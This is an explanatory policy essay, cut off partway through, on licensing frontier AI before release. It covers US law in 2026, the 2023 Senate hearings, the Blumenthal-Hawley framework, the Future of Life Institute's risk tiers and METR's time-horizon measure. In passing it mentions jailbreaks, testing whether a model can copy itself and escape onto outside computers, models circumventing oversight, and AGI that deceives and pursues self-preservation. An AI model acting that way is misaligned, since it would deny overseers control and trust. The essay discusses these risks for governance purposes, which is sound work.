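# Licensing autonomous general-purpose AI before release

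## What a license for AI would be

A license is official permission to do something that is illegal without it. Under proposals to license artificial intelligence, a company would need a public authority's permission before it trained one of the most capable AI systems, or before it let the public use one. American law already requires such permission for new drugs, aircraft and nuclear power plants. A licensing regime was the first of five pillars in the AI framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put forward in 2023, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a new bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, as a full licensing regime for advanced models. As of early December 2026, no federal law requires a license to train or release an AI model.

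### The three parts of a license

The law prohibits the activity by default, so a developer who goes ahead without permission breaks the law even if the system turns out to be harmless. The applicant must pass a test set by law before the authority lifts the prohibition. The authority can usually attach conditions to its permission, and it can later suspend or revoke that permission.

Removing any one of these changes how the arrangement works. Without the default, there is no prohibition for the permission to lift. Without a test, the applicant depends on an official's goodwill. Without the power to withdraw, the authority can judge a model only once, before release, which is risky for AI because people keep finding faults in a model for as long as they use it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, conceded that its own product has this problem in its *Statement on the US government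 directive to suspend access* (2026). The company doubted that any developer can currently make a model's safeguards proof against every "jailbreak", a trick for getting round them, and expected that someone would eventually find jailbreaks that work very broadly.

### What falls short of a license

Debates about AI often confuse licensing with several similar rules. Registration requires a developer to tell the authority that a model exists and who made it. Disclosure requires the developer to publish information for readers to judge, typically its safety plans and risk assessments. Under a mandatory audit, an independent evaluator tests the model or reviews the developer's own tests, but the law need not make release depend on the result. Liability after harm lets the developer release any model but requires it to pay damages if someone gets hurt.

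Under a licensing regime, an applicant might also have to register, publish its test results, hire an auditor and still face lawsuits later. The defining feature of licensing is that the developer may not lawfully go ahead until the authority has agreed.

Of the policies similar to licensing, blocking power is the hardest to distinguish from a license. It is the authority to stop a release that would otherwise be legal, so releases are allowed by default. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to give the federal government this power and impose a duty of care on AI companies. Anthropic has also said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it uses a fair and transparent process set by statute.

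Licensing and a government power to block releases have similar results when the authority is quick and well informed, since either keeps a dangerous model off the market. They differ when the authority is slow. Suppose an agency receives forty models in a year and has the staff to examine ten. Under licensing, the other thirty have to wait, including the harmless ones, and the delay hurts their developers. If the agency only has the power to block, those thirty are released unexamined and the public bears the risk. Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show that the system is safe enough, whereas a government with blocking power has to find the danger itself and act in time.

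### The systems in question

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer combines with a user's input to produce an answer. Training sets these numbers. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), calls the term "a moving relative benchmark" because a frontier model may be ordinary a year later. The think tank names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the American companies with a clear lead.

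A definition that changes every few months is awkward to write into a statute, so legislators have looked for a number. They usually choose training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A common legal threshold is 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations. Ten thousand processors, each performing a million billion operations per second, would need a little under four months of continuous running to reach it. According to *Five questions the US government should answer*, an article in Tech Policy Press, compute is appealing because a developer can measure it, knows it before training begins, and cannot use that much of it without expensive hardware. The article treats compute as a way to decide which models deserve a closer look, but rejects it as a definition of risk. Better algorithms produce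 more capable models with the same compute, and further training after the main run can change what a model does while adding few FLOP.

Compute also does not directly measure how a system behaves once it is running, so some proposals use autonomy and generality. Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without human direction or approval of each step. Generality is the breadth of tasks it can do, including tasks for which nobody specifically trained it. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. Agents can be more or less autonomous. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an organization that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, adds intelligence as a third property, meaning competence at cognitive tasks.

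A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous but can only clean floors. A chatbot that only answers questions is general, but a person must decide whether to act on its answers. Proposals single out the combination because a system that is both autonomous and general can act in many areas without a person approving each step. An error or misuse can then spread far before anyone notices, and testers cannot easily list in advance the situations in which the system will have to act. Aguirre goes further, arguing that the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence makes human beings so effective, and that a machine with high levels of all three could replace people wholesale and escape their control. Aguirre therefore proposes the strictest requirements for systems that combine all three, including guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone develops or deploys them. The narrower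 concern about systems acting without approval at each step does not depend on this prediction about superhuman machines.

A license could apply at the training, internal use, or release of a model. During internal use, the developer's own staff and software run the model before outsiders can. Release often happens in stages, with a few chosen partners getting access before the general public. It also takes different forms, which Dean W. Ball, who has written a draft statute on AI, distinguishes by "distribution mode". A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let customers send it requests, which Ball calls hosted inference. It can also put the model on the customer's device, or publish the weights for anyone to download, with or without the code and training data.

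If a license were required only for release, a company could use an unlicensed model internally for as long as it liked. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would require large developers to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developers would not need anyone's permission for that use.

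### US law in December 2026

*Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is the main federal document on the release of frontier models, and it provides for a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities to help decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The order does not list autonomy or generality as factors in that decision. A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models.

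An executive order alone could not have created a permit system, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. The administration would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and the journal expected courts to stop any permit system without one.

On June 12, ten days after signing the order, the administration used export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad, to restrict two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying it now needed a license to export them. Letters of this type apply to a single company and a particular item. The restriction covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers to be sure of complying.

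It is doubtful that the export rules reach that far. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export only if there is a "release" of that technology. Someone who uses a hosted model sends prompts and gets replies but never sees the weights or the source code. The Commerce bureau in charge of the rules has long classed cloud computing as a service outside them. Commerce could answer that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its replies, so access amounts to release. But the rules on exports to foreigners inside the country exempt compiled software, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. The essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts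 Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce withdrew the restrictions on June 30, so no court ruling was needed to end them.

By then OpenAI had changed its plans. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to. The wider launch got what Axios called a green light on July 8. The Center for American Progress, which recounts this sequence, concludes that the administration now runs a licensing system in all but name, without explicit authority from Congress. The think tank is a firm critic of the president, but others have used the same phrase. A White House official denied it, telling CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. ChinaTechNews reposted CNBC's report as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

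The practice is a poor match for the three parts of a license. There is no general prohibition, and no statute made OpenAI wait. If there is a test, outsiders cannot read it. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October that the administration had still not published its framework. Only the power of withdrawal is plainly visible, in the Anthropic letter, and its legal basis is the weakest part. The arrangement looks more like a power to block releases that officials exercise by request, with export controls in reserve. A company deciding whether to launch next week may see little difference between that and a license.

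Congress could replace all this with a statute but has not. Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills on December 4, and only one, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes AI bills still in committee while members look ahead to the new Congress that convenes in January. Bills not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

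The existing binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns, according to Center Forward (2026). Developers must report incidents within 15 days, according to Eastgate Software's *U.S. AI Regulations in 2026* (2026). New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) also requires developers to disclose how they mitigate major risks and to report safety incidents. Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal* by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), and both address catastrophic risk, meaning certain risks of death, serious injury or major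 property damage. Illinois has also passed a frontier law.

None of these laws requires a developer to ask permission. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks. ARI is an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, but its observation fits SB 53 and RAISE, which mainly require developers to describe their practices and report. A company with weak safeguards can largely comply by describing them accurately. The omission reflects what state legislatures were willing to pass. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding ones failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law.

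Even the modest state laws face federal opposition. An order that Trump signed on December 11, 2025 directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's deregulatory policy, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The Obernolte-Trahan draft bill would move the California, New York and Illinois requirements to the federal level and bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

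## The 2023 Senate proposals and the industry testimony

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress for a licensing agency on May 16, 2023, two months after the company released GPT-4. He was testifying before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, chaired by Richard Blumenthal, with Josh Hawley as its senior Republican. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the AI industry. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

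### Altman's three-part plan

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. Second, he proposed safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. A model would have to pass these tests before deployment. Third, he proposed that independent experts, not only the company and the agency, audit the model against the standards.

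This is a license in the full sense, with a prohibition, a test and a power of withdrawal. The self-replication test also had a precedent. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) notes that before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, examine whether the model could carry out certain autonomous actions. But this written statement proposes less than Altman did aloud, because it calls for "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold, and a company can satisfy a registration rule by submitting a form.

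Altman did not think GPT-4 should need a license. When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any scheme could cover so broad a technology, Altman answered that licensing was for later systems, as the field approached artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means a machine that matches people across most intellectual work.

A licensing requirement needs a threshold, and Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman where to set it. Altman said the easiest threshold would be an amount of training compute, which regulators would have to raise or lower as algorithms improved. He preferred a list of capabilities, which would be harder to write but more accurate. When asked for examples, he named the ability to manipulate a person's behavior or beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents.

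A model's capabilities indicate its danger more directly than its training compute does. But before training, a developer can only forecast those capabilities, so a capability threshold works much better for a license to release than for a license to train, and Altman wanted both. His persuasion example also fits badly with the exemption for existing models, because that threshold, taken literally, might already have covered GPT-4. Earlier in the hearing, he had named existing models' ability to manipulate and persuade as one of his greatest concerns, with an election a year away.

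### Safety reviews, rules for uses, and lawsuits

Marcus also wanted a license, but would have tied it to the size of the audience. He objected to companies releasing a product to a hundred million people without outside review. A release to one million or ten million could go ahead, and problems might surface while they were still small. Before wide deployment, the developer would present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is acceptably safe. On the model of the Food and Drug Administration, the developer would have to show that benefits outweigh harms, and qualified outside scientists would check the argument. An agency would then monitor released systems and could recall them.

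One of Marcus's examples, Auto-GPT, is awkward for any licensing scheme. It was open-source software that let a language model write code and use the internet with much less human direction. Marcus said it frightened him and wanted an agency to ask about cybersecurity before anyone released such software. Developers outside OpenAI built it a few weeks after the company introduced plug-ins for ChatGPT. A review of the underlying chatbot could easily have missed the autonomy, because it came from software that other people added later.

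Montgomery argued for what IBM calls precision regulation, meaning rules for particular uses of AI and none for the technology itself. She wrote that building a desk and building an airplane have different rules, though both jobs may need a wrench. Under this approach, companies would disclose what data they trained on and assess the impact of high-risk uses such as credit decisions or policing. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country needed an AI agency, she said "I don't think so". But IBM's opposition was softer than Graham made it sound. Montgomery allowed that some tools might need a license, and when Senator Cory Booker later asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialized, nimble agency, she answered "Oh, absolutely".

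Hirono identified the weakness in IBM's proposal to regulate AI by use. The same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a regulator cannot assign it to a single category of use. Montgomery's best reply was that existing regulators could act on current harms while Congress debated whether to create a new agency. Senator Chris Coons objected that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed.

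Hawley also objected that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and he proposed letting injured people sue AI companies in federal court instead. Marcus thought lawsuits would be too slow, since litigation can take a decade, and that existing law had gaps, for instance on mass-produced misinformation. Hawley answered that the threat of a suit is itself powerful. It is powerful for a company that expects to survive an accident and pay for it, but it offers less protection against a disaster large enough to bankrupt the company, which is the kind of harm licensing is supposed to prevent.

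### The July hearing

The subcommittee met again on July 25. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), has testimony from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

Amodei mainly proposed requiring new models to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before any public release. Outside parties and government security experts would run some of the tests. He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the system. If an official can stop a release because a model failed a test, the system is a form of licensing, and Amodei himself approvingly described its effect as "basically prior restraint". American courts use that phrase for government bans on expression before it takes place, and they presume such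 bans unconstitutional.

Amodei's urgency came from the risk of biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help someone make one. The models of the day could fill in some steps missing from textbooks and search engines, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would supply all the missing steps within two or three years, and he wanted restraints in place by 2025 or 2026. The extrapolation was a judgment by a company with a product on the market, and his testimony gave no figures that senators could check.

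He also acknowledged a weakness in his own proposal, and I know of no stronger objection to it from that year. He said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and that developers could not easily find all of a model's bad behaviors without first deploying it widely. He warned that without better measurement, a regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp".

Bengio asked for licenses for "people and organizations", with standard duties to evaluate and reduce harm, independent audits, and restrictions on systems whose risk is unacceptable. Altman's plan would instead license projects above some level of capability. Bengio also listed four things for governments to watch: who has access to a system, whether it acts as intended, how intellectually powerful it is, and its "scope of action", meaning how much harm it can do directly or through people. The last is the closest anyone came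 in 2023 to making autonomy a criterion. He guessed that good regulation could cut the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of perhaps 100, but did not explain how he reached that number.

Russell supported licensing, outside testing and a national agency, but put more weight on what happens after release. He said regulators should force a system off the market if it breaks certain rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons, and keep it off until the company can show that it will never break them again. He argued that no agency could match the money going into AGI startups, which by the figures he had seen was about $10 billion a month, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. But a company that stands to lose its whole business in a recall has reason to spend its own money on understanding its systems.

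### The scholarly version

Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues had published the fullest academic case for such a regime earlier that month, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Several worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and others at universities and think tanks. They gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a released model. Capabilities also spread through theft, open release or imitation.

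From this they derived three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials can see what companies are building, and a way to make companies comply. Licensing appears only in the last, as one option. An authority could instead punish violations afterwards, but the paper points out that a license applies beforehand, and that governments already require one in aviation, power generation and banking. Companies might need a license only for wide deployment, or for development as well. The proposed standards include risk assessment before deployment, outside scrutiny of the model, and monitoring after release.

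The paper is more cautious than Altman was at the hearing. It puts standards before licensing, which is the better order because a license can only enforce standards that exist. By Amodei's own account, the tests behind those standards were still primitive in July 2023.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on September 8, 2023. It is about a page long, and its licensing proposal is a single paragraph in the text from Blumenthal's office.

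The paragraph covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" and those that develop models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The general-purpose category resembles Altman's approach, and the high-risk category resembles IBM's. By naming GPT-4, however, the senators went further than Altman, who had wanted licenses only for later models.

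Licensed developers would have to register information about their models and maintain four programs: risk management, testing before deployment, data governance, and reporting of adverse incidents. These conditions apply to the company's practices, and the framework sets no test result that a model must reach. A company that tested diligently and recorded an alarming result would have met the testing condition, though a regulator might interpret "risk management" as requiring the company to act on that result.

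An independent oversight body would run the regime. It could audit companies seeking licenses, though the framework's paragraph on the body does not mention audits of companies that already hold one. The body would cooperate with other enforcers, possibly including state attorneys general with powers of their own, and report on technical developments and on economic effects such as job losses. Its staff would face "strong conflict of interest rules" to prevent capture and the revolving door, in which officials move between the regulator and the companies it regulates. The framework does not spell out those rules, but they address Hawley's complaint from May. His other idea went into the next pillar, which would let people sue AI companies for harm.

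The heading calls for a licensing regime, but the sentence under it requires companies to "register". The paragraph doesn't make it illegal to train or release a model without a license, and it doesn't provide for suspending or revoking one. It doesn't define "sophisticated", either by compute or by capability, and it is unclear whether the company or the model would hold the license.

The framework omits autonomy altogether, even though it borrows the term "safety brakes" from Microsoft. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) reports that the company called in May for safety brakes on AI that controls power grids, water systems and traffic networks, so that people could quickly take back control. The framework's examples of safety brakes are notice that AI is making a decision and a right to human review, which help someone whom a bank's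 software has turned down for a loan but do little about an agent acting on its own.

Supporters read the one-page framework as an outline whose details could be settled later. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* wholeheartedly backed the licensing clause and suggested ways to go further. CSET noted that Congress would have to define key elements before anyone could properly license AI firms. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023. The framework never became law. The two senators next tried to require approval before release in a separate bill, which Nextgov covered in *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

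### Microsoft and Nvidia in September

Four days after the announcement, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the subcommittee that the framework was "a strong and positive step" (Smith, 2023, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*). He called licensing "indispensable" in high-risk cases but admitted that it would not solve every problem (Quartz, 2023, *US lawmakers want regulations for high-risk AI models*). He drew a comparison with Boeing, which cannot sell a new plane to an airline until the Federal Aviation Administration certifies it (KUOW, *I don't want 13-year-olds to be your guinea pig*). Like Altman, he chose an example several generations beyond anything his company was selling, suggesting that a future "GPT-12" might need the same treatment.

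Akin's *Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023) records that Smith also wanted licenses for companies that run cloud infrastructure. This would give the government a second place to enforce the rules, since large models need large data centers. It would also require new companies to get a license before entering a market in which Microsoft was already one of the biggest sellers.

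William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, was much less worried. PYMNTS's *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI* quotes him as saying, "Uncontrollable general AI is science fiction." He also said that no company or country controls a chokepoint in its development. If he was right, an American license would mostly restrain Americans. Altman had argued the opposite in May, saying that few companies make competitive AI chips, which gives the United States leverage over everyone who needs them. Nvidia, the leading seller of those chips, had an obvious interest in which view prevailed. The third witness, the Boston University law professor Woodrow Hartzog, warned Congress against settling for half measures such as transparency and ethical principles.

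### Altman after 2023

Two years later, Altman had reversed his position. At a Commerce Committee hearing on May 8, 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him about following Europe into a heavy-handed system of prior government approval. Altman said it would be disastrous. He asked for a single, light-touch federal framework in place of fifty sets of state rules.

Cruz's wording invited that answer, and a person can favor a narrow license and still oppose a heavy-handed one. Altman was also partly consistent, since in 2023 he had already warned against slowing American companies down while China caught up, and had wanted licenses only for more powerful systems. But by 2025 those systems were closer. That February, OpenAI's safety report on its deep research tool had described its models as on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Altman's 2023 threshold, help with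 novel threats, was higher, but the risk was plainly approaching it. He did not use the occasion to renew his call for a licensing agency, so "reversal" seems a fair word.

Altman changed his position again in September 2026, backing Amodei's call for a slowdown in AI development, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Unlike the licensing he wanted in 2023, a slowdown limits how fast companies build more capable systems, and they could agree to one without any agency judging a particular model. He had rejected a slowdown in 2023, when he was asked about an open letter that sought a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 and said that audits and safety standards mattered more than a pause of a set length.

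### Were the companies asking for protection?

The suspicion that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted licensing in order to shut out competitors had already come up at the May 2023 hearing. Marcus, who favored licensing, warned of rules so burdensome that "only the big players can do it". Blumenthal made a similar point about rules that help "the big guys to get bigger". Some of Altman's answers gave grounds for it. He told Booker that having few companies at the frontier had dangers but also benefits, because there would be fewer to watch. When Kennedy asked who was qualified to run the new agency, Altman offered to send recommendations.

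Altman mainly replied that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, while startups, independent researchers and open-source projects below the threshold should be largely exempt. He also told Kennedy that he owned no equity in OpenAI, and Marcus, sitting next to him, vouched for his sincerity. Bengio and Russell, who were outside the companies, also supported licensing.

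The threshold would protect small companies that intend to stay small, but it would give less protection to one that hopes to overtake OpenAI. That company would eventually exceed the threshold and need its first license, while its rivals would already have compliance staff and would have helped design the tests. Altman's lack of equity is also weak evidence that he had nothing to gain, because a chief executive benefits from a company's success in other ways.

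His later change of position does not show whether he had supported licensing to protect OpenAI's lead or because he believed it would make AI safer. He abandoned it as competition grew and the models became more dangerous, which would seem to strengthen either motive. Politics may better explain the change, since by 2025 the White House and the Senate majority both opposed new restrictions on AI. The design of a license is easier to judge than the motives of the people who ask for one, and the 2023 proposals said little about design. The framework had a sentence on conflicts of interest, but no help for first-time applicants and no deadline for the agency's decision.

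## Which systems would need a license

Blumenthal and Hawley wanted to license "sophisticated" general-purpose models but did not define the word. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) is more specific. The institute, which takes AGI to mean "autonomous general intelligence", classifies AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. An assessor decides whether a system is strong in each property, and the number of strong properties, from zero to three, is its risk tier. Higher tiers place greater duties on the developer.

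| Property | What counts as strong | Strong | Not strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Can do many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight or intervention | Self-driving cars, robots, financial trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
| Generality | Has a wide scope, does tasks outside its deliberate training, and has a significant ability to learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars, image generators |
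| Intelligence | Matches human experts on the tasks it does best and, if the system is general, across a broad range of tasks | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

Google DeepMind developed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and MuZero, which plays games. OpenAI's leading reasoning model in early 2025 was o3.

A system belongs in Tier 4, regardless of the count, if its training took more than 10^27 FLOP or if it runs at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. Ten thousand processors that reach 10^26 FLOP in just under four months would need more than three years to reach the training limit. Reaching the operating limit would take a hundred thousand of them, all running one system.

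| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities, including simulated attacks with and without access to the system's internals |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with the developer's national authority | Approval of a company assessment that bounds the risk of major harm below an authorized level |
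| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan by the developer's national authority | Certification of a formal proof that the system meets its specifications, including controllability, cybersecurity, a kill switch that nobody can remove, and robustness to malicious use |
| 4 | Over either compute limit | Illegal until countries agree to lift the cap | Illegal until countries agree to lift the cap |

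Tier 3 requires two licenses, one to train a system and one to deploy it. Tier 2 also includes a license, because a company may not deploy until the authorities approve its assessment. If Congress wanted to license only the top tier, it would have to replace that approval with something lighter, such as an audit. The institute also wants approval from the authorities wherever people can use the system, but Congress could require only American approval, because a US statute cannot oblige other governments to run a licensing office.

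Aguirre published a close variant in March 2025 as a personal view, not the institute's policy. The training duties are the same, but for deployment in tier 3 Aguirre would accept a safety case showing that the risk of major harm stays within a limit. The institute insists on formal verification, a mathematical proof about how the system behaves. According to Aguirre, engineers can currently produce such proofs only for quite short programs and simple properties, so the institute's version would ban everything in tier 3 for now.

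The two versions also differ on autonomy. The institute counts what a system can do, while Aguirre also counts what someone can "easily" make it do. This addition changes how some well-known systems are classified.

### Working through the classification

AlphaFold is better than any human at its one task, so it scores one point, for intelligence, and falls in tier 1. GPT-4 is also in tier 1, because of its generality. In 2023 the senators named GPT-4 as the kind of model that should need a license, but under the tiers it would need an audit.

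A self-driving car is autonomous and narrow. Neither document settles whether it is intelligent, but that seems to depend on how well it drives. A car that matches an expert driver scores two, so its maker needs an approved risk assessment, while a car that drives worse scores one and needs only an audit. This result is odd for a safety rule, and it arises because the scoring counts competence as a hazard. That makes sense for a machine that might outwit people, but little sense for one whose main danger is crashing.

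The institute put o3 in tier 2, as general and intelligent, but on Aguirre's wording it arguably belongs in tier 3. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, timed human experts on a set of tasks and then gave the tasks to AI agents (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). An agent built on o3 succeeded about half the time at tasks that take people around 110 minutes. METR builds these agents by combining a model with a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. If adding a scaffold counts as easily making o3 autonomous, o3's tier depends on which version Congress copies.

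Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both on sale since November 2026, are plainly general, and their autonomy is hard to deny. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including Astra's predecessor, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

Intelligence is the contested criterion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and Astra, the two top scorers on Epoch's index of capabilities. A strict reading of "a broad range of tasks" could therefore put both in tier 2. But the institute counted o3 as strong because it reasoned at a human level and answered doctoral-level science questions. Fable 5.2 and Astra are far ahead of o3, so by that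 precedent they meet all three criteria.

### When ordinary products reach the top tier

The institute wrote tier 3 for systems it expected in the future. It describes AGI as able to deceive people, make long-term plans and pursue goals that by default include self-preservation. Less than two years later, companies sell general assistants that appear to meet tier 3's definition. A statute that copied that definition would outlaw the flagship products of at least two companies on the day it took effect, unless Congress exempted models already on the market or gave their makers time to apply for a license.

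The definition of Tier 3 covers much more than the danger it was written for. The institute could fairly reply that the tier is working as intended, since in 2025 it cited predictions that AGI would arrive within one to five years and wanted strict rules ready by then. But Tier 3 starts well below what Aguirre calls "full" AGI, a system that performs essentially all cognitive tasks at or above the level of top human experts, which no single person can do. An office assistant would therefore face the same rules as a system that might escape its makers' control, and an agency would probably spend most of its time on office assistants.

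Congress could set a higher bar, such as the ability to automate AI research, since a model that could do this might greatly speed up the development of its successors. METR's assessments suggest that current models fall short. In June, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR (2026) thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 (the same underlying model as Fable 5.2) could fully automate AI research.

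A license tier that began with models able to build their own successors would rarely apply today, though that may soon change. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that a METR study from November found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Such a tier would also apply too late for the authority to have a say in how a company trained its first model covered by the license.

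### Tools, permissions and the meaning of "strong"

People other than the developer can add autonomy to a model after it has been classified and released, as happened with Auto-GPT in 2023. Under the institute's wording, a developer could claim tier 2 for a model that asks for approval before each action, but every customer who turned the approvals off would be running a tier 3 system.

Aguirre's wording closes this gap because it covers what the model could do with a little modification. But under that wording, almost every capable general model counts as autonomous. Aguirre partly concedes this in a footnote, warning that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. If so, autonomy no longer distinguishes one frontier model from another, and most of tier 2 moves into tier 3.

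"Strong" has no agreed cutoff either. If a manager approves an agent's plan at nine in the morning and reads the results at five, it is unclear whether that is significant oversight of the four hundred steps in between. "Expert" might mean a typical practitioner or the best one alive. Aguirre rejects "human-level" as a definition of AGI because people's abilities vary too much for there to be a single human level, and the same objection applies to the expert level in the tiers. An agency could settle these questions by rule, but a company that needed a license on one reading and not on another would have a strong reason to sue.

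The number of properties a system has can also be a poor measure of its risk. MuZero, which plays games, has two. A narrow, passive AI system with expert knowledge of virology might have only one, but Aguirre suggests moving such a system to a higher tier because of what people could do with it.

The jump in duties between tiers 2 and 3 would also give developers a reason to remove just enough of one property to stay below tier 3. Some of this would be welcome, and Aguirre hopes that strict rules for systems that combine all three properties will push the industry toward systems that lack one. The tiers work as intended if a company trains a model without the ability to make long plans, but not if it keeps the ability and hides it behind a setting. An agency that reads only the paperwork may be unable to tell the two models apart.

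Aguirre recommends assembling capable systems from narrower components that people can monitor. But a developer could then register each component in a low tier, even though the assembled product belonged in a high one.

### Measuring autonomy in hours of work

A number would be easier to enforce than "many-step", and METR publishes the best-known candidate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

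p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half.

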